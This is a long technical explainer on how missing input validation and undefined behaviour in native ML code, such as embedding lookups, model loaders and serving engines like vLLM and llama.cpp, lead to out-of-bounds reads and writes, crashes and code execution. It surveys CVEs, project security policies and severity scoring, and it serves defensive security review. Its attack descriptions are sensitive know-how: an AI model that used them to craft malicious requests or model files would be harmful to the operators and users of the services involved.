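# Missing input validation and undefined behaviour as causes of security holes in machine learning software

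## How untrusted data reaches native code in a machine learning system

Researchers and application developers write most of their machine learning programs in Python, but the heavy arithmetic runs in *native code*, meaning C, C++ and GPU programs that a compiler has turned into machine instructions. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow connect the Python to the native code. Native code is fast, but it leaves programmers most of the responsibility for using memory safely. A C++ program can try to read or write at any address it computes, even an invalid one. A *serving engine*, such as vLLM or llama.cpp's server, loads a trained model and answers requests for it over a network.

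Much of the data that reaches native code comes from untrusted sources, such as user requests and downloaded models that other people have trained. *Input validation* means checking that data meets the code's assumptions before the code uses it. Without this check, a malformed request or model file can crash the system, expose the contents of its memory or, in the worst cases, let an attacker run code on the machine. Even a request for row 1,000 of a table whose rows run from 0 to 999 can be enough to cause such a failure.

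### A table of 1,000 rows

The basic object in these systems is the *tensor*, an array of numbers. *PyTorch internals* (ezyang, 2019), an introduction by PyTorch developer Edward Z. Yang, describes a tensor as a block of memory, called the *storage*, and a description of how to read it. The description includes the *shape* (the size of each dimension), the element type, the offset at which the tensor begins in the storage, and one *stride* per dimension. A stride is the number of elements to move forward in memory when the index along that dimension increases by one.

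To find an element, the program multiplies each index by its stride and adds up the results:

address = start of storage + (offset + index₀ × stride₀ + index₁ × stride₁ + …) × bytes per element

Strides allow several tensors to share one storage. In a 2 × 2 tensor stored row by row, the first column is every second element, so a stride of 2 describes it without copying the data. However, this description is stored separately from the memory, and the formula that locates an element does not include a check that the two match.

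A table with 1,000 rows of 64 four-byte numbers occupies 256,000 bytes, or 256 bytes per row. Its strides are 64 and 1 and its offset is 0, so row *i* begins 256 × *i* bytes from the start.

| Index | Where the row begins | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | byte 0 | the first row |
| 999 | byte 255,744 | the last row |
| 1,000 | byte 256,000 | whatever follows the table in memory |
| −1 | byte −256 | whatever precedes the table in memory |

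The formula gives an address for all four. Reading or writing at either of the last two is an *out-of-bounds access*, meaning it falls outside the block of memory the program allocated.

Language models contain a table of this kind. A model receives text as *tokens*, fragments of words that each have a number, and first looks up a row of numbers for each token. This is an *embedding*, which the PyTorch documentation for *torch.nn.functional.embedding* describes as a simple lookup table whose number of rows is the largest possible index plus one. The same arithmetic applies to real vocabularies, which are much larger than 1,000 tokens.

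### From a client's request to the kernel

According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a prompt sent to a vLLM server first reaches an API server process, which handles the HTTP connection, turns text into token numbers and loads any images. That process passes the result to the engine core, where a scheduler decides which requests to run in each step. The engine core hands the work to worker processes, one for each GPU. Inside each worker, a model runner prepares the input tensors and runs the model, which is an ordinary PyTorch module.

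The prompt is now a tensor of token numbers, and the model calls PyTorch's embedding operator. An *operator* is one operation that a framework offers on tensors, and the native code that carries it out is a *kernel* (unrelated to the Linux kernel). *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the layers between the model's code and the kernel. Model developers use documented Python functions, which wrap *bindings*. Framework tools generate these bindings to convert Python arguments into C++ ones and call the right kernel. Some of the Python functions check their arguments, while others pass them on unchecked. Python code can also call the bindings directly, even where developers aren't meant to, so a check that exists only in the outer Python function is easy to bypass.

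Between the binding and the arithmetic, PyTorch has to choose which version of the code to run. *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher* (ezyang, 2020) describes the dispatcher, which makes this choice, as a glorified if statement that uses information about the input tensors. In the 2019 account, some of whose class names are now out of date, the first choice depends on the device and memory layout, and a later one depends on the element type. All of this information comes from the tensor's description. For the tensor of token numbers, the dispatcher uses the fact that it holds 64-bit integers on a GPU, and chooses the same code whether or not one of those integers is 1,000.

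So the value reaches the kernel unchanged unless someone wrote a check for it. Kernel authors are supposed to write one. ezyang's outline of a kernel puts error checking on the inputs first, before allocating the output and doing the computation, and says "Don't skimp on it!" Convenience tools do not replace this check. PyTorch's tensor accessor, a helper for reading single elements, checks once that the tensor has the expected number of dimensions and element type, but does not check each access after that. For the example table, the accessor would confirm a two-dimensional array of 32-bit numbers, then compute an address for row 1,000 without checking that the row exists.

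### From a model file to memory

The table came from a *model file*, which holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and metadata about them. In vLLM, each worker process loads the weights for its own GPU, so the workers can load a large model in parts. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters has about 810 GB of weights, which 16 GPUs can share at roughly 50 GB each if each worker loads only its part.

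To load a tensor, a loader reads its shape and element type from the file, multiplies the dimensions to get the number of elements, and multiplies that by the element size to get the number of bytes. All of these figures depend on what the file's creator wrote. The loader then obtains a block of memory and fills it from the file. Suppose the metadata gives a table 1,000 rows of 256 bytes each, but the file supplies data for only 900, and the loader accepts both. The storage then ends at byte 230,400. Row index 950 is valid according to the shape but falls outside the block, so a kernel that checks indices only against the shape will accept it.

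Model files can also carry the indices. Some formats store the computation as well as the weights, including constant arguments for its operators. In 2021 the developers of TensorFlow patched a flaw of this kind in TensorFlow Lite, the version of the framework for phones and small devices. The code for two lookup operators neither supported negative indices nor checked for them, according to *CVE-2021-37687* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An attacker who wrote negative values into a model could read arbitrary data from the heap, the region where a program allocates memory as it runs. This is the case in the −1 row of the table above, except that the index comes from the model file instead of a user.

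### What a bounds check does

The check that the example needs is one line of C++ in front of the address computation:

```cpp
if (index < 0 || index >= num_rows) return error;
const float* row = table + index * 64;
```

The check needs both halves. Without the first, −1 passes because it is less than 1,000. −1 is likely to occur because it refers to the last element in ordinary Python, and programs also use it to mark a missing value.

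On a CPU, PyTorch's built-in embedding operator checks that each index is within the table's range. *Embeddings index out of range error*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, shows that passing index 10 to a table of 10 rows raises a Python exception with the message "index out of range in self". The calling program can catch the exception, refuse the request and continue running.

Serving engines also check earlier. vLLM's input processor compares the largest token number in a prompt with the vocabulary size and rejects the request if the number is too high. The tokenizer (the component that turns text into tokens) and the model can have vocabularies of different sizes, and for some models each contains entries that the other lacks, so the code uses the larger of the two limits. For a request option that raises or lowers the odds of chosen tokens, vLLM has checked both bounds, rejecting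 any token number below zero or at or above the vocabulary size.

An *assertion* is a check that stops the program when it fails. Developers use assertions for conditions they believe will always hold, but an attacker whose input can make one fail can shut down the service. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes such a case in vLLM. With certain models, a request that supplied ready-made embeddings in place of text made an assertion fail in the engine core, which shut down the whole server. Any remote user with permission to request a completion could do this.

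### What may happen without one

If the kernel has no check, the outcome depends on what is at the computed address. The address may be outside the pages of memory that the operating system has given the program, in which case reading it normally crashes the program. On a shared server this is a denial of service, because one client's request also ends the requests of all the others.

Often, though, the neighbouring memory belongs to the same program, so the read succeeds. The kernel then copies 256 bytes of unrelated data into its output as if they were a row of the table. Those bytes might be part of another user's request or of a secret key, and they leak if the output is returned to the client. Otherwise, the model computes with garbage, which may be hard to notice.

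An out-of-bounds write is worse than an out-of-bounds read because it replaces whatever was in that memory. It can happen in operators that store results at positions given by an index tensor. The overwritten data may be the record that the memory allocator commonly keeps just before a block of heap memory, or a pointer that determines which code runs next. An attacker who controls what gets written, and where, may be able to take over the program. Christou and colleagues found an out-of-bounds write in the TensorFlow kernel that computes edit distance (the number of changes that turn one sequence into another). The inputs that triggered it included an index tensor with a huge negative number.

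### Undefined and unspecified behaviour

All three outcomes result from *undefined behaviour*, the C++ term for an action on which the language standard places no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array or dividing an integer by zero. The program may crash, produce a wrong number, or do anything else. The compiler may also assume that such an action never happens, which can lead it to delete safety checks.

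In the example table, index 1,000 gives an address one past the end of the array. C++ permits a program to compute that address but not to read from it. For index −1, even computing the address is undefined behaviour.

A missing check and undefined behaviour therefore cause the security hole together. The expression `table + index * 64` is well defined for every index from 0 to 999, and a program that only received those values could run for years without trouble. The missing check lets in a value for which the expression's behaviour is undefined. A repair can either reject that value or rewrite the operation so that every value has a defined result.

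*Unspecified behaviour* is much milder than undefined behaviour. The standard allows several outcomes without requiring a particular one. For example, a C++ compiler may call either function first in `f(b) + g(b)`. The program might print its lines in a different order on another machine, but this does not make it read memory that isn't its own.

Framework documentation uses both words, and the difference matters. TensorFlow's gather operator does the same job as the lookup in the example. According to TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.Gather*, the CPU version always checks that indices are in range, while on a GPU an out-of-range index results in "safe but unspecified behavior", possibly an error. The documentation for the related Python function states that the GPU version puts a 0 in the output. Elsewhere, TensorFlow's documentation states that indices are "never validated on GPU", which seems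 to conflict with the other two descriptions. Presumably "validated" there means "checked, with an error on failure", since code can hardly substitute a 0 without comparing the index with the bound. Under that reading, a request for row 1,000 on a GPU returns a row of zeros, which may make the model's answer meaningless but does not expose other data in memory.

According to its manual, MindSpore, a framework from Huawei, raises an error for a bad index on CPUs and GPUs, but on Huawei's own Ascend chips the results "may be undefined". The manual may not be using "undefined" in the C++ sense, but anyone responsible for security would have to treat the phrase as a warning about memory and check the index before it reaches the chip.

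### When legal requests produce an illegal index

Checking incoming requests is not enough, because a program can also produce a bad value itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, published in July 2026, describes a case close to the running example. It concerns speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. In vLLM before version 0.24.0, a particular sequence of valid requests could make the component that handles rejections produce a token number equal to the vocabulary size, like index 1,000 for a table of 1,000 rows. vLLM then converted the number to −1 and wrote it into the draft model's next input, which passed it to the embedding lookup. An assertion on the GPU failed and the worker crashed, so all other clients' requests also failed until someone restarted it.

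No check on the incoming prompts would have caught this. The assertion did at least turn a possible memory error into a crash.

*CVE* is the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, each with a number that starts with the year. *CWE* is a catalogue of the types of weakness behind them. The vLLM flaw falls under CWE-20, improper input validation, and the TensorFlow Lite flaw under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10, based on judgements about how an attacker gets in and what the attacker gains. Lutra Security lists the vLLM crash at 7.5, for an attack over the network that needs no account and harms only availability. OSV's *CVE-2021-37687* (2021) lists the TensorFlow Lite flaw at 5.5, even though it exposes the contents of memory, largely because it was scored as an attack that requires local access to the machine.

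That assumption is reasonable for an app on a phone. It would be wrong for a website that runs any model its visitors upload, and the site's owner should be very skeptical of the 5.5. Projects also disagree about which bugs deserve a CVE number.

### Attacks on a model whose code works

Two better-known attacks on machine learning systems need no such bug. An *adversarial example* is an input, often a picture with changes too small for a person to notice, that an attacker has designed to make the model misclassify it. In *prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Both attacks work even when every index is in range and every kernel does what its author intended. They exploit what the model learned, so bounds checks don't prevent them. Better training, however, doesn't stop a kernel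 from reading out of bounds.

The results can look alike, however. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* that an attacker who can write to the right place in memory could overwrite the classifier's answer or redirect the program to skip the model. Someone who sees only the misclassified picture could not tell which of the two attacks had happened.

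An early study by Xiao and colleagues examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch (PyTorch's predecessor) and described three routes for an attacker, which later work still uses: malformed inputs to a running application, malformed training data, and malformed models that developers obtain from others. The study divided the software into three layers: the application and its model at the top, the framework in the middle, and at the bottom the general-purpose libraries that the framework uses to read images, sound and other files. Few application developers ever look at the lower two layers. At the time, TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and relied on 97 Python modules, while Caffe had only 127,000 lines but relied on 137 other libraries.

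All 15 of the CVEs that the paper lists are in the bottom layer, the libraries, and 11 of them are in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing package. One was in NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, where an empty input sent a padding function into an endless loop. A crafted sound file could therefore hang a TensorFlow program that classified city noises. In another case, OpenCV read the number of colours in an image's palette from the image file and copied that many entries into a buffer with room for 256. A crafted picture gave the researchers remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. OpenCV's developers responded to a related bug by adding input validation, in the form of a function that rejects images whose width, height or total number of pixels is out of bounds.

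Xiao and colleagues called their work preliminary, and the evidence is uneven across the three routes. They demonstrated attacks with malformed inputs, but for training data and models they mostly argued that software flaws would make known attacks easier to carry out or harder to spot. For instance, if a framework and an ordinary image viewer decode the same file differently, a person inspecting the training data sees a different picture from the one the model learns from. They also wrote little about the frameworks' own kernels, where later researchers found many flaws. Christou and colleagues counted more than 280 CVE numbers issued for memory safety problems in TensorFlow alone in 2021 and 2022.

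## Deciding whose data is untrusted and which bugs count as vulnerabilities

A missing bounds check becomes a security problem when an attacker can supply the bad index. It is a nuisance in a script that reads its author's own data, but a serious risk on a public web server. A *trust boundary* is the point where data from someone who may be hostile passes into code that relies on it. Anyone who runs a service has to work out where its trust boundaries are. The developers of frameworks and serving engines define their own boundaries in security policies, which set out the bugs they will treat as vulnerabilities. These boundaries often differ from the service's, and the service's owner is then responsible for bugs that expose the service but fall outside the developers' policies.

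### Listing the inputs

Developers can find the boundaries by listing every kind of data that enters the system, noting who chooses its contents, and identifying the first native code that relies on it, since any check has to come before that point.

Request fields that look like harmless settings should also be treated as untrusted data. llama.cpp's server accepted a request option called `n_discard`, the number of old tokens to drop when the model runs out of room for text. According to Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026), the server did not check whether this number was negative. A negative value produced a reversed range and a negative offset, which made the native code write out of bounds.

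Suppose a company runs a public text-generation service on several machines with vLLM, and lets its users upload models. Its list might look like this:

| Input | Who controls it | Where it first meets native code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | any client | the embedding kernel, after the tokenizer |
| Request options | any client | code that uses them as counts, ranges or token numbers |
| Images and audio | any client, or the owner of a linked website | the decoding library |
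| Ready-made embeddings | any client, if the feature is on | the tensor loader and the operators it calls |
| Uploaded weights and settings | the uploader | the file loader, then the model's kernels |
| Python code packaged with a model | the uploader | none needed: the code simply runs |
| Messages between machines | anyone who can reach the ports | PyTorch's distributed features |
| Cached compiled kernels | anyone who can write to the directory | the GPU, when vLLM loads them |

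The second column needs the most care, because the person who sends a request may not control all of its data. If a client sends a link to a picture, whoever runs the website chooses the bytes that the server downloads. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for people who deploy the engine, recommends limiting downloads to a list of permitted domains and using a setting that stops a permitted site from redirecting the server elsewhere.

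An attacker who controls a file also controls the size declared in its header. vLLM limits audio to 600 seconds, but a false sample rate in the header can make a long recording appear short, so a separate limit caps the decoded audio at 256 MiB. Embeddings have the same problem. A *sparse tensor* stores only the nonzero elements, their positions and a declared shape, so a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM checks the declared size against a 2 GiB limit before allocating the memory.

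"Any client" may include more people than the owner expects, because vLLM's API key protects only addresses that begin with certain prefixes, such as `/v1`. Someone without a key can use `/invocations` to run the same model, or `/update_weights` to change it. The vLLM project recommends putting a reverse proxy in front, which is a server that forwards only requests to addresses the owner has chosen to expose.

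PyTorch's distributed features, which pass messages between machines, accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without any checks, so messages that look internal can come from outside. vLLM uses these features even on a single machine, and by default one of them listens on every network interface. A firewall therefore has to block untrusted connections, because the software does not. vLLM also has an optional tool that runs model-written code in a container, and by default the container may be able to reach the internal network. A client who can influence the model through a prompt may then be able to send messages to the unprotected ports from inside the firewall.

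Uploaded models are the biggest addition to the list. vLLM can load LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model, while it is running, and the guide warns against letting untrusted clients do even this. A service that accepts whole models is much more exposed and should run each uploader's model in its own sandbox.

### What the projects promise to fix

The developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch describe models as programs, and regard running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. The reason given in TensorFlow's policy is that the operations available to a saved model are so powerful that users should assume it can execute arbitrary code. A *checkpoint*, a file of saved weights, can also be dangerous. If a program builds a file path from a string stored in the checkpoint, the checkpoint's author can choose which file the program opens.

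A flaw in model loading still counts as a vulnerability when it breaks a specific security promise. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, describes loading a checkpoint with the option `weights_only=True` as secure to the developers' knowledge. In OSV's *PyTorch* advisory for CVE-2025-32434, the reporter quotes this assurance and shows that a file loaded this way can still run code, a flaw the developers fixed. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) covers a later memory corruption flaw in the same option, with a severity score of 8.8. The developers had already added the option's limitations to the policy in October 2025, according to the change log of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

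vLLM has a similar promise. Its users can refuse to run Python code that comes with a model, but two of vLLM's model files ignored the refusal. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026) also scores that flaw at 8.8.

For operators, TensorFlow's rule is much stricter. Its developers recognise memory corruption as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". The attacker has written no part of a benign model and can supply only its inputs. Calling the gather operator from Python with index −1 therefore does not demonstrate a vulnerability, even if the kernel reads out of bounds, but getting the same index into the kernel by sending text to a published language model might. The developers also ask reporters to demonstrate the exploit on one of Alphabet's own published models, which could exclude a flaw that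 is exploitable only in another company's private model.

TensorFlow's policy also names the input formats that its developers consider safe to accept from strangers: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV, two raw formats and protocol buffers (a Google format for structured data). JPEG is not on the list, so a photo website that follows the policy has to sandbox its JPEG decoder. "Safe" means that the developers will treat a bug in handling these formats as a vulnerability, not that there are no bugs. TensorFlow's security advisories include a PNG decoder bug in 2022 that used memory after it had been freed, and a crash in 2023 on GIFs with several frames.

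llama.cpp narrowed its policy on 11 January 2026, when the project merged a change by the maintainer ngxson (2026), in *security*. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* had until then invited private reports of any vulnerability outside a few excluded topics. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* now covers only listed directories, requires a working proof of concept, and excludes bugs in the server that can only cause denial of service. The `n_discard` flaw would presumably still qualify because it corrupts memory.

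Parts of llama.cpp's new security policy are hard to reconcile. The policy covers the server, but users are also advised not to expose the server to an untrusted network, and nothing under the heading that contains this advice counts as a vulnerability. In the discussion of the change, ngxson (2026) wrote nearly the opposite, that the security programme for the server should cover only public network deployment. Anyone who runs the server in public should probably not rely on either reading.

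vLLM's *Security Policy* sorts flaws by severity instead. It puts denial of service in the moderate category, which the developers fix in public, while they prepare repairs for flaws that run code in private. The same remote crash is thus a moderate vulnerability in vLLM and an ordinary bug in llama.cpp.

| Project | Malicious model | Malformed input | Crash without memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
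| TensorFlow | excluded | counts for the safe formats; operators must pass the benign-model test | excluded if one model brings down a shared server |
| PyTorch | excluded, unless it defeats `weights_only=True` | mostly left to the user, who should check it first | no general rule |
| llama.cpp | excluded, though the code that reads model files is covered | counts in the covered directories | excluded for the server |
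| vLLM | counts if it defeats a protection the user chose | counts | moderate severity |

All four projects tell users to keep traffic between machines on a trusted network. For llama.cpp, this includes traffic to the RPC server, which lets one machine compute for another. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes an assertion in this server that a remote attacker can trigger.

### Why TensorFlow's count fell

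TensorFlow once had more published vulnerabilities than any comparable project, and now has almost none. stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*, a page on a vulnerability-tracking website, gives these numbers:

| Year | New CVEs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 7 |
| 2020 | 35 | 42 |
| 2021 | 201 | 243 |
| 2022 | 164 | 407 |
| 2023 | 22 | 429 |
| 2024 | 1 | 430 |
| 2025 | 2 | 432 |
| 2026, so far | 0 | 432 |

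New TensorFlow CVEs fell from 201 in 2021 to 164 in 2022. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports "exponential growth" in TensorFlow's vulnerabilities, from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. The last two figures exactly match the running totals (added here), while 34 is close to the number for 2020 alone.

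Lai and colleagues took their data from the NVD, so the official database matches the tracker stack.watch up to the end of 2022. For 2023, stack.watch and Debian, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, each list 22 TensorFlow CVEs. Each list has one entry that the other lacks, because stack.watch counts by publication date and includes a flaw in third-party Java code that loads TensorFlow models. Debian lists no TensorFlow CVEs with a later number. TensorFlow itself published 200 advisories for 2021, 170 for 2022 and 20 for 2023.

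The later entries also mostly differ in kind from the earlier ones. The 2024 entry is for a crash that already had a 2023 number. The two 2025 entries cover an operator that returns random results and a crash in TensorFlow Serving, a separate program.

A change in policy, less searching and safer code could each explain why TensorFlow's advisories fell from 170 in 2022 to 20 in 2023. Searching clearly matters, because a few groups found a large share of the flaws. TensorFlow credits at least 42 of the 2022 advisories to one laboratory at Brown University, where Christou and colleagues built IvySyn, and marks another 39 as discovered internally. Neither source appears in the 2023 list, where a team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accounts for 15 of the 20. Losing those two sources would have cut the count even if the code and the policy had stayed the same.

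The advisories almost stopped after March 2023. Of the 22 CVEs that stack.watch counts for that year, 21 date from March, and only two more operator flaws have followed, the crash published in 2024 and the random results in 2025. Repairs to hundreds of kernels must have removed many bugs, but safer code would probably have produced a gradual decline, so a change in the rules seems a more likely explanation for the sudden stop.

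TensorFlow probably adopted the benign-model test between March 2023 and May 2024. A copy of its policy saved on 20 May 2024 includes the test. Before the change, the project often issued CVEs for bugs that required an attacker to write the model. GCVE's *CVE-2021-29591* describes a TensorFlow Lite model whose parts call each other in an endless loop, and one of the March 2023 CVEs concerns a model with an impossible number of input channels. Today's policy would exclude both. In June 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported a model file that ran hidden code when loaded, and was told three days later that the risk did not meet the threshold for escalation.

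Policy is therefore the best explanation for why there have been almost no CVEs since 2023, and less searching is a likely reason for the smaller batch in March 2023. It is unknown how much safer the code has become, but someone could find out by running the tools of 2022 on the current version. Until then, a count of zero for 2026 is very weak evidence about whether TensorFlow's kernels check their arguments.

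### The dispute over PyTorch's reports

PyTorch's CVE count rose instead. stack.watch's *Pytorch Pytorch* lists one CVE in 2022, none in 2023, three in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In version 1.13.1, PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues* had a few lines on how to report a problem and no list of exclusions. The project adopted a policy much like TensorFlow's in the meantime, but a project's policy binds only its own developers. Other organisations can also assign CVE numbers, and one of them, the vulnerability database VulDB, accepted several reports that PyTorch's policy would exclude.

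One of these is CVE-2025-2953, which concerns `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d`, an operator that keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. The original submission reported a floating point exception, an arithmetic error that stops the program. VulDB's *PyTorch 2.6.0+cu124 torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d denial of service* marks the entry as disputed. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) says that the flaw's "real existence" is "still doubted", and that PyTorch's policy warns against unknown models. These are separate objections, because the policy affects only whether the crash counts as a vulnerability, not whether it happens.

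The maintainers argue that an attacker who controls the model or the calling code does not need a bug to do damage. One example is CVE-2025-3000, a memory corruption flaw in `torch.jit.script`, which compiles Python code into a form that PyTorch can run without Python. Anyone who can feed their own code to this function can normally run any Python they like in the same process, and could read its memory or delete its files without the bug. On this view, a bug is a vulnerability only if it gives an attacker some ability they lacked before. Otherwise, every crash that programmers can cause on their own computers would need a CVE number.

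Bug reporters answer that real services pass user data to these operators. This argument is explicit in the text of CVE-2023-25661, one of TensorFlow's last, which describes a failed assertion in a three-dimensional convolution. According to the text, the operator is common in modern networks and companies could deploy such models as cloud services, but it gives no example of a service that was at risk.

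vLLM provides the missing example. Clients of vLLM can send ready-made embeddings as PyTorch tensors, if the owner turns this feature on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes how vLLM passed these tensors to PyTorch's `to_dense` operator, which expands a sparse tensor into an ordinary one, without checking them first. An invalid tensor could make the operator write out of bounds, which might let any user with access to the interface run code on the server. The model was benign and the calling code was vLLM's own. The attacker controlled only a request.

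vLLM added a check, but it relied on a PyTorch setting shared by the whole process. When several requests arrived together, one could switch the setting off while another still needed it, so invalid tensors could reach the operator again, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557*. Version 0.26.0 fixed this. Nor is vLLM the only product with such a feature: NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes one that accepts tensors in PyTorch's format, also switched off by default.

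Both sides are right about some of the reports. The maintainers have the better argument about `torch.jit.script`, since a service that compiles strangers' Python has already given them control. The reporters are right that an operator's author can't know who will supply its arguments. `to_dense` would have looked purely internal until a serving engine exposed it to network input. A policy that excludes operator bugs by default leaves the makers of serving engines to discover such exposures themselves, and vLLM needed two attempts to close this one.

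### How severity scores mislead

The contested reports also show that a severity label may mean little. The description of CVE-2025-3000 classifies it as "critical", which normally means a CVSS score of at least 9.0. OSV's *PyTorch is vulnerable to memory corruption through its torch.jit.script function* (2025) scores it 5.3 on version 3 of the scale and 1.9 on version 4, and rates it low overall. Debian's *CVE-2025-3000* calls it a minor issue and leaves it unfixed. The description of CVE-2025-2148 also calls it critical, but OSV's *PyTorch Tuple Handler is Vulnerable to Memory Corruption* (2025) scores it 5.0 and 2.3 on the same two versions.

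Severity scores can also be too high. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-204* (2025) describes two PyTorch functions that show "unexpected behavior" when used together, but gives no attack. It was scored 7.5, well above the memory corruption in `torch.jit.script`, on the assumption that anyone on the network could use it to shut down the system. CVE-2024-7804, which concerns PyTorch's features for communication between machines, has an even higher score. According to GitLab's *PyTorch* page, the advisory's publishers withdrew it because it describes known functionality, but Corgea, a security company, still lists it at 9.8.

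Scorers who agree on the facts can also give the same bug different severity scores. VulDB scores CVE-2025-2953 at 3.3, while the NVD scores it at 5.5. For CVE-2026-4538, a flaw in loading one of PyTorch's model formats, PT Security's *PT-2026-26969* (2026) gives 7.8 because it assumes a severe effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. NixOS, another Linux distribution, assumes a slight effect and gives 5.3. vLLM's policy associates denial of service with scores from 4.0 to 6.9, but the crash in its speculative decoding has a published score of 7.5.

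Even the list of affected versions can be unreliable. *CGA-85mf-557v-cqww* (2025), from the software supplier Chainguard, marks CVE-2025-2953 as fixed in the company's package of PyTorch 2.7.1, while Debian still listed its newest PyTorch package as vulnerable on 4 December 2026. A security scanner could therefore flag one system and not the other, even though both run much the same code.

The list of inputs is a better guide than any of these numbers. For each CVE, the owner of a service can look up the affected operator or loader and check whether anyone untrusted can supply the argument that triggers the bug. For CVE-2025-2953, the answer depends on how the example service handles uploads. If it lets uploaders include their own Python code, they can call the pooling operator with any arguments, but they don't need the bug because they can already run code on the service. If it refuses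 such code and runs only the model types built into vLLM, uploaders choose weights and settings, and the owner has to find out whether any setting reaches that operator. If it accepts TensorFlow's saved models instead, uploaders choose the operators and their constant arguments, so every unchecked kernel in TensorFlow is exposed to untrusted input, including those that will never get a CVE number.

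## Checking operator arguments: the common missing checks in tensor code

The owner of a service that runs other people's TensorFlow models needs to know how kernels usually fail. A few mistakes cause most failures, and someone who knows them can go through an unfamiliar kernel argument by argument and look for missing checks. The main examples here are TensorFlow flaws that were fixed long ago, chosen because TensorFlow's developers publicly explained which checks each kernel lacked. Many of these flaws would not count as vulnerabilities under the project's current policy.

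| Class | What the code relies on | The check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty tensor | the tensor has a first element | the number of elements is above zero |
| Mismatched shapes | related arguments agree in size and number of dimensions | compare them with each other |
| Index out of range | each index refers to an existing element | compare it with both bounds |
| Size overflow | the product of the dimensions fits its integer type | test before multiplying |
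| Narrowing | a 64-bit value still fits after conversion to 32 bits | test before converting |
| Division by zero | a stride, block size or similar divisor is not zero | reject zero |
| NaN or a huge fraction | a number with a decimal point converts to a valid integer | a range test that NaN fails |
| Reachable assertion | some condition is never false | an ordinary check that returns an error first |

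### Empty tensors

An empty tensor has a zero in its shape, such as 0 × 64, and contains no elements. Empty tensors are legal and common, and a filter that removes every row of a table produces one. Many kernels start by reading the first element of some argument, perhaps to learn how many rows follow, but an empty tensor has no first element. Its data pointer may be *null*, a special value that refers to nothing, and reading through a null pointer normally crashes the program. If the pointer is not null, the kernel reads whatever comes next in the heap.

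TensorFlow's `RaggedTensorToTensor` operator takes a *ragged tensor*, whose rows have different lengths, and pads it to make an ordinary rectangular tensor. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-29608* (2021), the kernel checked that one of its input tensors was not empty but did not check the others, so an attacker could cause a null pointer access or an out-of-bounds heap access.

The source code contained several checks against the heap access, but they used `DCHECK`, a macro that has an effect only in debug builds, which developers compile for testing. The release builds that users install therefore lacked these checks, although a reviewer would have seen them in the source and a developer would have seen them work in a debug build.

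A C++ *reference* is another name for an existing object. Creating one from a null pointer is undefined behaviour even if the program never reads through it. TensorFlow's advisories include a case in `QuantizedMaxPool`. Code that only rearranges a model can contain the same kind of mistake. In CVE-2021-37689, an optimisation step for TensorFlow Lite models read the first entry of a list of dimensions without checking whether the list was empty. Lai and colleagues reproduce the fix, which added three lines that return early if it is.

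### Mismatched shapes and ranks

Operators that take several tensors usually need their shapes to agree. For instance, a kernel receives a sparse tensor as three ordinary tensors, which hold the positions, the values and the shape. For three nonzero elements in a matrix, the positions form a 3 × 2 tensor, with one row per element and one column per dimension. The values tensor has three entries and the shape tensor has two. Since these are separate arguments, a caller can pass any combination of sizes.

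`SparseAdd` adds two sparse tensors, which it receives as six ordinary tensors. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-29609* (2021), its kernel already had many checks on these inputs, but it did not check whether the tensors were empty or whether the number of columns in the positions matched the length of the shape. If an attacker sends the 3 × 2 positions with a three-entry shape, code that reads three coordinates for each element will expect nine numbers where there are only six, and read the last three from beyond the end of the block. In TensorFlow, attackers could also write outside the allocated heap memory.

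The number of checks in a kernel is therefore a poor guide to its safety. A reviewer has to work out which relations the arithmetic depends on and look for a check on each one.

Operators also need to check a tensor's number of dimensions, called its *rank*. A kernel written for matrices reads the size of the second dimension, but a plain list of numbers has no second dimension. The kernel then uses whatever value it reads instead as a loop limit or part of an address.

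### Indices out of range

The request for row 1,000 of a 1,000-row table belongs to this class. An index can also select a dimension instead of an element, as in an example from PyTorch that Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues (2024), in *Checker Bug Detection and Repair in Deep Learning Libraries*, describe. A helper function took two dimension numbers, `k` and `l`, but checked only one of them:

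```cpp
TORCH_CHECK((unsigned)l < dims.size());
```

The repair added the same test for `k`. The test first converts the index to an unsigned type, which cannot hold negative numbers, so it needs only one comparison instead of the two used for the embedding table. An index of −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 and fails the comparison with the upper bound. The shortcut is correct, but a programmer who later removes the conversion as unnecessary could reopen the hole by letting negative indices through.

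An operator with one missing check often has another. `DynamicStitch` merges several tensors by writing their contents to positions that the caller supplies. In 2022, the TensorFlow project disclosed an out-of-bounds crash in this operator caused by missing validation, and the next year it disclosed an out-of-bounds read in the same operator.

### Overflow in size calculations

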